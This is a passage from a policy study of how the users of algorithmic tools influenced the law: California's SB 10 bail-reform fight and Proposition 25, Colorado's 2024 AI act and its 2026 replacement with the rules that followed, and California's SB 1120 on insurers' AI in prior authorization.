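The Chief Probation Officers of California, the association of county probation heads, also shaped the rewrite, according to San Jose Inside. There is no dated list of its requests like the council's, but one section of the act appears to have been written for its members. It let a court give the scoring work to a "qualified local public agency" and defined that term in a way that fits a county probation department, requiring experience in judging risk, advising courts on sentencing, supervising offenders and employing peace officers, who have police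 powers. A court could do the scoring itself only if it first found that the qualified agency was unwilling or unable. Money for supervising released defendants would go only to departments that took on the scoring.

SB 10 named Santa Clara County, whose independent pretrial office had been Hertzberg's model, as an exception. Another clause barred agencies mainly responsible for arrests, which ruled out police and probably most sheriffs. Jim Salio, president of the Chief Probation Officers of California, welcomed the bill's passage in *CPOC President's Statement on Passage of SB 10* and called his members experts in risk assessment. The clause is strong evidence that whoever drafted it had probation in mind, though the drafters could have been the judges, who already relied on probation officers for sentencing reports.

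There is less evidence of the workers' influence. SEIU, whose members include court employees, sponsored both versions of the bill. The final act required public employees to do the scoring and gave employee representatives a say in how the council divided the money among courts. Both provisions suited a public-sector union, but SEIU is not known to have publicly requested either one.

Hertzberg also faced other pressures. The Assembly had rejected a similar bill by Rob Bonta, an Alameda Democrat, in 2017, so Hertzberg needed new supporters regardless of the judges' views. A state appeals court had also ruled for Kenneth Humphrey, a San Francisco man who had spent nearly a year in jail because he couldn't pay bail, which made the existing system harder to defend. But neither pressure explains why the new version followed the council's letter so closely. On this record, the courts' influence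 on the text is better established than that of police in Virginia or court officials in Idaho.

### The sponsors who left

The same changes split the original coalition. Within days Human Rights Watch, the public defenders' association and the NAACP dropped their support. The ACLU of California withdrew as a sponsor and became neutral, objecting that the bill lacked independent pretrial agencies, stronger protection for defendants and data for detecting racial bias. It opposed the bill the following Monday. SEIU and the Western Center on Law and Poverty stayed in the coalition.

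Silicon Valley De-Bug's *Letter of Opposition to California's False Bail Reform Bill (SB10)* gives the fullest reasons for opposing the bill. De-Bug had joined the reform effort because it wanted to get people out of jail, and its organizers thought the new bill would keep more of them in. They accepted that scores might have a use in setting release conditions. They objected to scores counting toward detention when an agency with police powers controlled them and the publication rules had been removed. The final act did replace those rules with court data sent to the Judicial Council and an outside evaluation by race, gender and income, which was due in 2024 and dependent on funding.

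It is unclear whether SB 10 would have increased California's jail population. That depended largely on how judges used their new discretion, and voters had just recalled Judge Aaron Persky over a lenient sentence, the state's first judicial recall in more than 80 years. In Baltimore, the jail population rose in the year after judges had to stop setting bail that people couldn't afford, because the judges detained people instead. In New Jersey, which nearly abolished money bail and used risk scores, the jail population fell by 20 percent.

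The best estimate for California came two years later from the Public Policy Institute of California, a research group. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* reported its findings, which were based on 2015 arrest data. Under the bill, about 142,500 people arrested for misdemeanors who had stayed in jail longer than 12 hours would have left within that time. About 3,000 people accused of felonies who had bailed out within hours would have waited up to 36 hours for a score. These findings favor the bill's defenders, but they cover only the first days after an arrest, and the critics were mostly worried about the weeks and months after a judge ordered detention.

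According to LegiScan's *CA SB10*, the Assembly passed the rewritten bill on August 20, four days after the new text appeared, by 42 votes to 31. Eight Democrats voted no, and no Republican voted yes. The bill needed 41 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, and the judges' endorsement may well have been decisive. Brown signed the bill on August 28.

### The bail industry's signatures

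Hiltachk filed his request for a referendum the next day. In California, opponents of a new law can suspend it by collecting signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and voters then decide whether it takes effect. The bail industry needed 365,880 signatures in 90 days. It turned in 576,822 with six days to spare, and about 409,500 of them were valid (Pislar and Puleo 2020, *Proposition 25*). The measure qualified for the ballot in January 2019.

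SB 10 would have started in October 2019, but the vote was not until November 2020, so bail agents gained 13 more months of business whatever voters decided. They had collected about $560 million in fees in 2018.

The campaign also fits Olson's account of small groups. California had about 2,500 licensed bail agents but only 20 or so insurance companies backing their bonds, according to Ghosh's *Proposition 25*. By mid-September 2020, opponents of the law had raised roughly $9 million, nearly all from the industry, including $2.7 million from Triton Management Services, the parent of Aladdin Bail Bonds. The $9 million equaled 1.6 percent of the industry's annual fees. By Olson's reasoning, a firm with more than 1.6 percent of the market would have gained by paying for the whole campaign itself, if victory were certain and fees were all profit. Neither was true, but the law also threatened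 income in every later year, so a large company still had ample reason to pay.

The courts and probation departments had no comparable way to fight. Public agencies in California can't spend public money on campaigning. Their expertise and access to the governor, which had helped them in August 2018, counted for less with millions of voters. Private donors supplied most of the money to defend the law. Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft, and his wife Connie gave $2.5 million each. John Arnold, whose foundation had developed the Public Safety Assessment, gave $1.5 million.

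### An odd alliance

The campaign against Proposition 25 brought together groups that agreed on little else. In the last column of this table, "for" means in favor of keeping SB 10.

| Group | Bill of 2017 | Rewrite of August 2018 | Proposition 25, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail agents | Against | Against | Against |
| Police groups | Against | Against | Mostly against |
| SEIU | Sponsor | Sponsor | For |
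| Western Center on Law and Poverty | Sponsor | Sponsor | For |
| ACLU | Sponsor | Neutral, then against | Southern branch against, northern neutral |
| Human Rights Watch | For | Dropped support | Against |
| Public defenders' association | Sponsor | Dropped support | For |

Law enforcement was unevenly divided over SB 10. Probation chiefs had welcomed it, and Diana Becton, the district attorney of Contra Costa County, signed the official argument for keeping it. The California Peace Officers' Association and more than two dozen sheriffs wanted it overturned. One possible reason is that probation would have run the new system, while sheriffs would have kept the jails and lost bail as a way to bring people back to court. But police unions had opposed the bill in 2017, before it had any clause favoring probation, so this division of work can't fully explain the split.

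Orange County's sheriff, Don Barnes, pointed to the emergency rules that had set bail at zero for many nonviolent offenses during the pandemic. He said 31 percent of the people released in his county had committed new crimes. That number can't show that bail works better without the rate for people who had paid bail. The emergency rules also weren't a test of SB 10, because they set bail by type of offense and involved no judgment of each person's risk.

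The official argument against the measure, printed with the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*, began with objections to the algorithm. Alice Huffman, president of the NAACP's state conference, wrote that computer models "may be good for recommending songs and movies" but hurt communities of color when they decide who leaves jail. A retired judge described a relative stuck in jail "at the mercy of computers". Further down, Riverside County's sheriff warned that the law would endanger public safety, and the signers said it would make the release of defendants during the pandemic permanent. Voters could therefore find two opposing reasons to vote no on the same page, that the law would jail too many people and that it would release too many.

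Supporters replied that judges, not computers, would make the decisions. This was only partly accurate, because under SB 10 an office would have released low-risk people and held high-risk ones before any judge was involved.

That February, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a national nonprofit that had promoted risk scores for years as the alternative to money bail, announced that it no longer supported them. Its leaders had concluded that scores built on arrest and court records carried past discrimination into new decisions, whoever designed the tool. The dispute over bias was old by then, as Idaho's had shown, but few organizations had changed sides so publicly. The reversal especially hurt the case of the judges and probation chiefs who used the scores, because they had defended them as settled expert practice. Probably few California voters heard of it.

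### The result

Voters rejected the law by 55 percent to 44, according to an unofficial count in a CalMatters story that Local News Matters published three days after the election. The Bay Area voted to keep it, and Los Angeles County voted against it by the same margin as the state. An October 2019 poll had found that 39 percent of likely voters wanted to keep the law, 32 percent wanted to cancel it and 29 percent were undecided. If that poll was right, most undecided voters went on to vote against it.

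Hertzberg blamed the bail industry's "millions of dollars" for the defeat. But by CalMatters' count, supporters of the law spent $15 million and opponents spent $8 million. The opponents' figure may be too low, since they had already raised about $9 million by September, but supporters almost certainly had more money in the end. As in the federal cases that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, money mattered less than which side was defending the existing system. A "no" vote meant keeping bail as it was, and some voters choose "no" when unsure. Supporters also complained of confusing wording, a place at the bottom of a long ballot, the split among civil-rights groups and a year of controversy over the algorithms. The terminology also worked against them, because the proponents of a referendum are the people who want the law struck down, so Pislar and Puleo call those urging a "yes" vote the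 opponents.

The result does not fit Culpepper's theory well. Under the theory, public attention hurts business, yet bail agents, an unpopular industry, won a public fight for their own survival. Voters may have been judging the algorithm more than the industry, as the industry's ballot arguments strongly encouraged them to do. The theory fits the algorithm's users better, since judges got their text in an August rewrite that drew little attention and lost it in a public vote.

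Without the signatures the bail industry gathered, there would have been no vote, and SB 10 would have taken effect despite objections from the ACLU and the sheriffs. The industry's influence on the result is harder to measure, because civil-rights groups and police gave voters other reasons to reject the law. The tool's deployers had persuaded the legislature and the governor, but they lost to an industry that the tool would have replaced.

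### What the courts kept

Before the vote, California was already carrying out parts of SB 10 through other programs. The 2019 state budget gave the Judicial Council $75 million for pretrial pilot programs in more than a dozen counties. One of the programs' stated goals was to expand the use of risk tools whose factors and weights were public. The programs did not depend on SB 10, so the referendum could not stop them.

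To address the ACLU's criticisms, Hertzberg also introduced Senate Bill 36, on pretrial risk tools, which became law in October 2019, according to LegiScan's *CA SB36*. It applies to any pretrial agency that uses a tool, with or without money bail. The agency must validate the tool at least every three years by checking that people with higher scores miss court or get arrested more often. It must also publish information about how the tool works, and the Judicial Council must report on results and possible bias. These requirements were stricter than Idaho's law of the same year, which required no validation, but much easier to meet than the proof of no bias that Idaho had considered.

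In 2021, a year after the vote, the legislature funded pretrial programs statewide through a budget bill. The Chief Probation Officers of California's *SB 129 (Chapter 69, Statutes of 2021)* explains that courts must contract with a county department for these services. The bill excludes departments whose main work is arrests or prosecution and expressly allows probation departments. SB 10 would have given probation departments first claim on the work, but courts could now choose any eligible county department. Probation departments could still do the work with state money, and opponents could not end their role through a referendum on bail.

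The courts kept the scores, the funding and much of the administration, but they did not get an end to money bail. They also lost the rules that civil-rights groups had feared most in SB 10, under which a high score would have held someone until arraignment and counted toward detention afterward. Bail agents kept their business under tighter limits. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court ruled in Humphrey's case that judges may not keep people in jail only because they can't afford bail. The ruling gave defendants some of what SB 10 had promised, without requiring a score.

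Lawmakers could fund the scores in 2019 and 2021 with little of the publicity that surrounded Proposition 25, because the money came through budget bills and the scores did not threaten anyone's livelihood. Judges who received a score could still set bail, so bail agents had no reason to collect signatures against it. The statewide program does not show how much courts were relying on scores in 2025 or 2026, because a county can have a contract with its probation department and a validated tool while its judges go on setting bail much as before.

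## Colorado: banks, hospitals, employers and the general AI law, 2024–2026

The laws in Virginia, Idaho and California each governed one kind of tool used by public agencies. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law covering nearly every important decision that software helps to make about a person, from a mortgage to a school place. It imposed the same duties on banks, hospitals, insurers, schools and employers at the same time, and gave them more than 20 months to prepare or to get it changed. The legislature delayed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a lighter one in 2026.

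### What the 2024 act asked of deployers

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a deployer's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. This meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected trait. Because impact counted as well as treatment, an employer could break the rule unintentionally, perhaps by buying software that ranked women lower and never checking it.

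"Reasonable care" gives managers little practical guidance, so the act added specific duties. A deployer that performed them all would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

A hypothetical trucking company with 300 employees that used purchased software to rank job applicants needed a written program for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination, modeled on a recognized framework such as NIST's. It also needed an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, known limits and any risk of discrimination, which it had to repeat every year and within 90 days of a major change to the software. The company had to list on its website the kinds of high-risk systems it used.

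The company also had to tell each applicant, before deciding, that software would play a substantial part. If it turned her down, it had to tell her the main reasons, how the software contributed, and the type and source of the data. She could correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the applicant could not sue under it.

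### Clauses that some sectors already had

The 2024 text gave several groups of deployers special treatment, and insurers got the strongest protection. Any insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on insurers' algorithms was "in full compliance" with the AI act, without anyone having to show that the two laws were equally strict.

Banks and credit unions had a deemed-compliance clause with more conditions. It applied only if their examiners enforced published rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination and action to reduce it. An institution that could not prove this had to obey the act like any other lender.

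The act's exemption for health care providers excused hospitals from very little. It covered AI recommendations that a provider had to take action to implement, but only if they were "not considered to be high risk", and nearly all the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. Hospitals benefited more from the exemption for systems that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared.

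Firms with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk program, the impact assessments and the website statement if they didn't train the software on their own data, used it as its developer intended and passed on the developer's assessment. They still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. The law had no special provision for schools or larger employers.

The text does not show who asked for these provisions. A sector with its own regulator usually wants a clause like the insurers', but a legislator who had worked on the insurance law could have written it without being asked.

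### Delay, a working group and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on May 17, 2024, despite doubts about it. Health Law Advisor reports that in a letter to the legislature that day, he noted that the act was among the country's first attempts to regulate the AI industry on such a scale. He urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on February 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Any claim about lobbying over the next two years should take this request into account.

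In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators passed a bill that moved the start date of the state's AI act to June 30, 2026, and left the rest of the act largely intact, according to an updated article by Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. The delay gave deployers five more months without duties under the act. The new date fell seven weeks after the end of the 2026 legislative session.

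Polis then convened a working group of interested parties. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reported that supporters of the group's work later told senators the talks had taken six months and hundreds of hours. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a complete draft bill dated March 2026, would have repealed and replaced the 2024 text. The draft was labelled "Version: KILO". Kilo stands for K, the eleventh letter, in the radio alphabet, so ten drafts may have come before it.

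On April 9, 2026, xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded, sued over the 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice intervened within weeks, according to AI CERTs, a certification company that publishes AI news. The replacement law does not take effect and repeal the 2024 act until January 1, 2027, so the act's duties formally applied from June 30 until then. But Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement had stopped after xAI sued. As a result of a developer's lawsuit, deployers did not have to comply in practice during those six months.

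Legislators introduced the new bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026. Its sponsors included Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act. The legislature passed it on May 12 (Digital Policy Alert, *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, 2026), a day before the session was due to end. Polis signed it on May 14.

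### The two laws side by side

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) dropped the attempt to prevent discrimination in advance but kept most of the duties to inform people. It uses the term "automated decision-making technology" for software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for a decision about someone.

| Duty of the deployer | 2024 act | 2026 act | Change for deployers |
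|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None, though older discrimination laws still apply | Gone |
| Risk program | Written policy with regular reviews | None | Gone |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None | Gone |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | None | Gone |
| Website statement | Kinds of systems in use and how the deployer manages their risks | None | Gone |
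| Notice before a decision | Directly to each person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough | Lighter |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, AI's part, type and source of data | Within 30 days, the decision and AI's part, with details of the data on request | Lighter |
| Correction | Chance to correct wrong data | Same, but not scores, predictions or opinions | Slightly lighter |
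| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the software | Mixed |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Proof of compliance, for three years | Similar |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defense for firms that find and fix violations | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 | Lighter |

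The law firm Davis Polk (2026) listed the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments among the old act's most controversial elements. The new act also covers fewer uses. The old act covered AI outputs that assisted a decision and could have changed it, while the new one requires that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The new act also drops legal services and excludes fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and sanctions checks, which banks run constantly.

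In other ways the new law is broader. It expressly covers employees and job applicants, and it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). A firm with 40 employees has lost its exemption, but the duties it was exempt from no longer apply to anyone.

### What each sector got

Nobody spoke against the bill when a Senate committee heard it on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) sorts the speakers into those for the bill, those who wanted amendments and a neutral one, the working group's facilitator. It records positions without arguments. Comparing them with the text shows which groups were satisfied, and the legislature's treatment of each sector differs a good deal:

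| Deployers | Clause in the 2024 act | Clause in the 2026 act | Their spokesmen on May 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and doctors | Narrow exemption | Broad exemption, except for employment | For |
| Insurers | Deemed compliant | Deemed compliant, except for employment | None spoke |
| Banks and credit unions | Deemed compliant, on strict conditions | Federal credit notices may double as state ones | None spoke |
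| Schools | None | Existing student-record procedures are enough | For |
| Employers in general | None | None | Asked for amendments |

Hospitals did best, because the main duties no longer apply to organizations that federal health-privacy law covers, except in employment decisions, or to contractors for the work they do on those organizations' behalf. A hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and can include it with its other patient notices. If software helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial aid, the hospital must explain the software's role and tell the patient how to correct errors or ask for a review.

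The Colorado Hospital Association and the state's emergency physicians testified for the bill. No dated letter shows the hospitals asking for the exemption, so it isn't certain that they caused it. But one detail suits them closely. A health care provider qualifies only if it operates "from a location within Colorado", so a telehealth company based elsewhere must obey rules that don't apply to a Denver hospital. This fits George Stigler's account of regulation that protects producers from outside rivals. The financial-aid disclosures probably came from patient advocates, since the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a patient advocacy group, also supported the bill.

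Schools got a more modest clause, which lets those that follow the federal student-records law handle AI notices, corrections and appeals through the channels they already use for student records. The association of school executives and the state's teachers' union testified in support. The clause avoids duplicate paperwork and keeps the right to an explanation, so legislators had a reason to write it whether or not schools lobbied.

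The clause under which insurers can be deemed to comply with the AI law still covers their insurance business but no longer covers their own hiring. The new act also lets the state's insurance commissioner, a regulator insurers already know, write rules on what they must tell customers.

Banks and credit unions lost the most. Their deemed-compliance clause was replaced by a much narrower one. Federal law already requires a lender to send a notice when it turns down a loan, and under the Colorado act that notice counts for state purposes if it "also satisfies" the state's requirements. A lender can therefore avoid sending a second letter by adding a few sentences with the information Colorado requires. A bank must also let customers correct the personal data behind a refusal. The exceptions in Colorado's general privacy law, including one tied to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial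 privacy, do not apply to this right, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explains.

No bank, credit-union or insurance association appears among the speakers on May 5. The closest was the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and asked for amendments. Banks may have written to the committee or argued their case in the working group, but if they asked to keep the 2024 clause, they failed. Perhaps the clause no longer seemed worth fighting for once the costly duties were gone, especially since its conditions had always made its protection doubtful.

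The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, speaking for business at large, also asked for amendments. Hospitals and schools, each with a narrow request, got clauses and testified in support. Employers in general got no clause and were still asking for changes, though they too benefited from the removal of the heaviest duties. This pattern is roughly what Olson's argument about small groups predicts.

### Who pays when software discriminates

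Deployers and developers both benefited from the end of impact assessments, but their interests conflicted on liability. The 2026 act leaves the rules on discrimination to older laws but requires courts to divide fault among deployers and developers by their relative share. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The act does not itself create joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the full $100,000 from either company, but it leaves such liability in place where existing law allows it.

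A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If an employer bought a program for planning warehouse shifts and used it to choose whom to hire, the developer would owe nothing under this section. Under a related clause, a general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. An employer who ranks résumés with one anyway would probably bear the act's duties alone.

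Deployers got a ban on shifting the cost of discrimination claims by contract. Before the act, a software company could insist on a clause making customers reimburse it for such claims, and a small employer had little choice but to sign. Under such a clause, the employer in the example would have paid the developer's $30,000 as well. The act voids these clauses where they cover a company's own discriminatory acts or omissions. This also applies to deployers, so a large bank can no longer demand that its supplier pay for the bank's own mistakes. The ban does not protect a deployer that misuses the software if the developer supplied the required documentation.

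The result looks like a bargain between AI developers and the businesses that use AI, in which each got the protection that mattered most to it and neither escaped liability entirely. The public record does not show who proposed which clause. In *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado Senate Democrats praised the bill for "not being onerous on developers or the businesses who use AI technology", so the sponsors wanted to satisfy both groups.

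### What consumer and labor groups lost and kept

Consumer, labor and civil-rights groups were divided over the bill. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified in support. Consumer Reports, a local of the Communications Workers of America, the Boulder Area Labor Council, the workers' legal group Towards Justice and the research institute Data & Society asked for amendments.

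The greatest loss was that the 2026 act doesn't require deployers to look for discrimination. A rejected applicant can learn from the new notices that software scored her, but she can't tell from her own score whether the software ranks women lower. That pattern appears only across hundreds of applicants, whose records the employer or the developer holds. An impact assessment would have required the employer to analyze that risk every year and keep the results, which the attorney general could have demanded to see.

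The groups kept the rights that individuals can use themselves. A person can find out that software played a part, correct the data and ask for a review. The definition of human review is stricter than before. The reviewer must be trained, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. On request, a person can also learn the software's name, version and developer, which would help a lawyer bring a case under the older discrimination laws. The act confirms that both the employer and the developer can be liable under those laws.

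Neither act let individuals sue for a violation of its own terms, so the groups did not give up a right to sue in 2026. Because the ACLU and the disability coalition supported the new law, it is hard to describe it as something deployers imposed. These groups may have thought a law with fewer duties was safer than one that a court might strike down or the legislature might delay again, but the committee's summary does not include their reasons.

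### Who else wanted a lighter law

Deployers had many allies, so their own influence is hard to isolate. The strongest alternative explanation is the governor, who asked for changes in a 2024 letter, set up the group that wrote the replacement and could veto the result. Deployers may have influenced him first, since he had to deal with industries that might leave the state, but his letter predates any request from them on record.

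Developers gained as much as deployers did. The 2024 act had also required developers to use reasonable care, document their bias testing and report discrimination to the attorney general. In 2026 they kept only the duty to give deployers documentation and notice of important changes. The Colorado Technology Association sent two speakers to support the bill. The American Innovators Network, which represents technology start-ups, asked for amendments and was the only speaker that appeared to represent investors' interests. Start-ups and hospitals would both have welcomed the removal of the impact assessments, and the record does not show how much influence each had on that change.

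The lawsuit probably had less influence than its timing suggests. xAI sued on April 9, but the working group had already drafted a replacement for the whole 2024 text in March. The suit and the Justice Department's intervention may have hurried legislators and made holdouts more willing to settle, but the June 30 deadline would have done the same without any suit. Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws gave everyone another reason to prefer a modest law that might survive.

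The 2026 act had broad support among legislators. It had 45 sponsors, including 19 of the 35 senators, compared with nine for the 2024 act. By 2026, few people defended the law in its original form.

The clauses that only one sector needed are the best evidence of deployers' influence. Developers had no reason to care whether a hospital was in Colorado or whether a school could reuse its student-record procedures, so these clauses probably came from the sectors themselves or from legislators thinking of them. The larger change, from preventing discrimination to informing people, suited deployers very well, but the governor and the developers would have pushed for something like it anyway.

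### The fight moves to the attorney general

The 2026 act left important questions to Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. According to the official schedule in his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until July 13, 2026, and filed draft rules on August 11. It asked people to comment by September 4 if they wanted their comments reflected in a revised draft. The hearing was on October 26.

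The rulemaking was a quieter setting than the legislature, and trade groups that had not spoken on May 5 wrote long letters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, wrote during the informal round. Its letter, *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), is dated July 13. The Mortgage Bankers Association announced a joint letter from national and Colorado mortgage lenders (MBA 2026). The securities industry's association and the consumer lenders followed in early September.

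Employers cared most about when a tool counts as materially influencing a decision. The August draft offered two tests, and the choice between them would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers. A revised draft of October 6 adopted the test called Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported that choice and acknowledged that the revision included constructive changes in response to the September comments.

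Under the October draft, the department would presume that software had influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed that output, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The Chamber still objected, arguing that this presumption confuses correlation with causation.

Suppose a recruiter and a program each reject 80 of every 100 applicants, and the recruiter glances at the program's scores but gives them no weight. By chance alone, the program will also have rejected about 64 of the 80 people the recruiter rejects. The department would presume that the program influenced all 64 rejections, though it influenced none, and the employer would owe each of those applicants an explanation unless it could rebut the presumption. But applicants can't know whether the recruiter ignored the scores, and the employer has the records. The October draft also let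 employers rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

The October draft also raised the question of how to divide responsibility between deployers and developers. It required a deployer to name the specific sources of a person's data, such as a particular data broker, court or school, and presumed that the deployer knew which sources its software vendor had used. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, and it wanted the presumption dropped. Its case against naming sources is weak, because the act's wording is "types, categories, and sources". It has a stronger case against the presumption, because the act requires these details only to the extent that the developer has passed them on. Ogletree Deakins (2026), another employers' law firm, reported that the attorney general's office had asked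 for advice on this division of responsibility. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, noted that the August draft extended duties to "midstream developers", which suggests that the department was trying to reach companies between the original developer and the deployer.

The business groups' main requests had mixed results:

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine to twelve months before enforcement | Consumer lenders, US Chamber | Refused in the October draft, which kept January 1, with a promise of lenient enforcement |
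| A narrower presumption of influence | US Chamber | Partly met in the October draft, with more ways to rebut the presumption |
| Categories of data sources instead of names | Securities industry, US Chamber | Refused in the October draft |
| Loan servicing and debt collection left out | Securities industry | Refused in the final rules |

Consumer lenders were the first to ask for more time. In September, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA 2026) requested nine to twelve months of good-faith compliance or non-enforcement. It argued that a lender could not responsibly set up human review, with trained staff and access to the evidence, "in a matter of weeks". The department answered in a cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that a policy statement doesn't bind anyone and asked for twelve months in the text of the rules,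 or at least staged dates with human review first.

At the October 26 hearing, technology, banking and other business groups again asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer advocates criticized the same draft as too lenient. Kara Williams of EPIC, the privacy group, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The two sides objected to different provisions, so their complaints don't show that the draft was balanced. It could be too strict on data sources and too loose elsewhere.

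Financial firms suffered their clearest defeat in the final rules. In September, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA, 2026) asked the department to exclude "servicing, maintenance, and collections activity" from the definition of a financial or lending service. The adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2. Software that helps a lender decide how to treat a borrower who has fallen behind can therefore trigger the act's duties. The department had good legal grounds for refusing SIFMA's request, because the act's clause on creditors mentions "the servicing" of credit.

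The rules also define when a company may decline a request for human review. SIFMA had sought limits on this point, asking that a presumption about "basic human need" cover food, shelter, clothing and medical care, but not lending.

Deployers had about four weeks between the report of the final rules and January 1, but they need a formal grace period less than their letters implied. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Chamber wanted him to say that this exception covers systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. Enforcement may also be light, because the legislature gave the department $46,190 to carry out the act in the budget year that began in July 2026, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

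## Health care: hospitals, doctors and insurers on different sides

The 2026 rewrite of Colorado's AI law gave hospitals a broad exemption. In other disputes, hospitals and doctors have asked for more regulation of AI, usually AI that somebody else sells or uses. Insurers use software to judge doctors' requests for treatment, hospitals use it to predict which patients will get worse, and doctors use it to write notes and bills. Each group is therefore sometimes affected by software that another group uses. An obvious guess is that a group resists rules on the AI it uses on others and asks for rules on AI that can override its own judgment. A California law on insurers and two federal rules on clinical software offer a test of that guess.

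### How an insurer's software reviews a request

Health insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorization, before a patient gets an operation, a scan or an expensive drug. Insurers also review care while it is going on and again when the bill arrives. Together, these checks are called utilization review, and the main question is medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this care.

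In a typical automated system, the doctor's office sends a diagnosis and supporting records, and the software compares them with the insurer's criteria. It can immediately approve a request that meets the criteria. A request that doesn't should go to a nurse or doctor working for the insurer, who sees what the software flagged. Newer tools learn from past claims to predict what the decision should be. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning for such tasks.

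Prediction causes most of the trouble. A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for rehabilitation too early for patients on Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Suppose a program like this finds that past patients similar to an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip spent a median of 17 days in a nursing facility (an invented figure). About half of those patients needed longer. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 is treating the median as her prognosis. If she also has a slow-healing wound, her doctor can see that in her chart, but the prediction may not account for it.

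When an insurer denies coverage, the patient may go without care and the hospital may go unpaid, so doctors and hospitals both had reasons to want limits on insurers' AI tools.

### The doctors' bill

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1120 in February 2024. Its sponsor was the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, according to Senator Josh Becker's office. The association promoted it as the "Physicians Make Decisions Act". In the first version, printed as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the only new duty was that a licensed physician supervise any AI tool that informed a decision on a doctor's request. The bill then grew:

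| Subject | February 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A physician supervises the tool | A physician or other competent provider "with the same or similar specialty" as the doctor asking | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional, of any specialty |
| What the tool may do | Inform any decision | Not supplant the provider's decision | Same, and it may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
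| Data | No rule | The patient's own history and circumstances | Same, and never only a group dataset |
| Discrimination | No rule | Banned for a long list of traits | Banned where it breaks state or federal law |
| Inspection | No rule | Open to inspection | Open to state regulators for audits |

Three insurers' associations, including the national group America's Health Insurance Plans, answered with a joint letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) quotes it. The insurers said that they had used automated tools for years, never in isolation, and that much of the bill seemed to mirror federal guidelines. They objected to the specialty clause, which they said went "well beyond existing law" and would add costs.

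The insurers had a point about the clause's reach. Although the bill was about algorithms, the clause applied to every denial based on medical necessity, so the doctors were also changing who could overrule them when no software was involved. If a rheumatologist asked for a drug, only a rheumatologist or someone in a closely related field could have turned the request down, so each insurer would have needed reviewers in dozens of fields.

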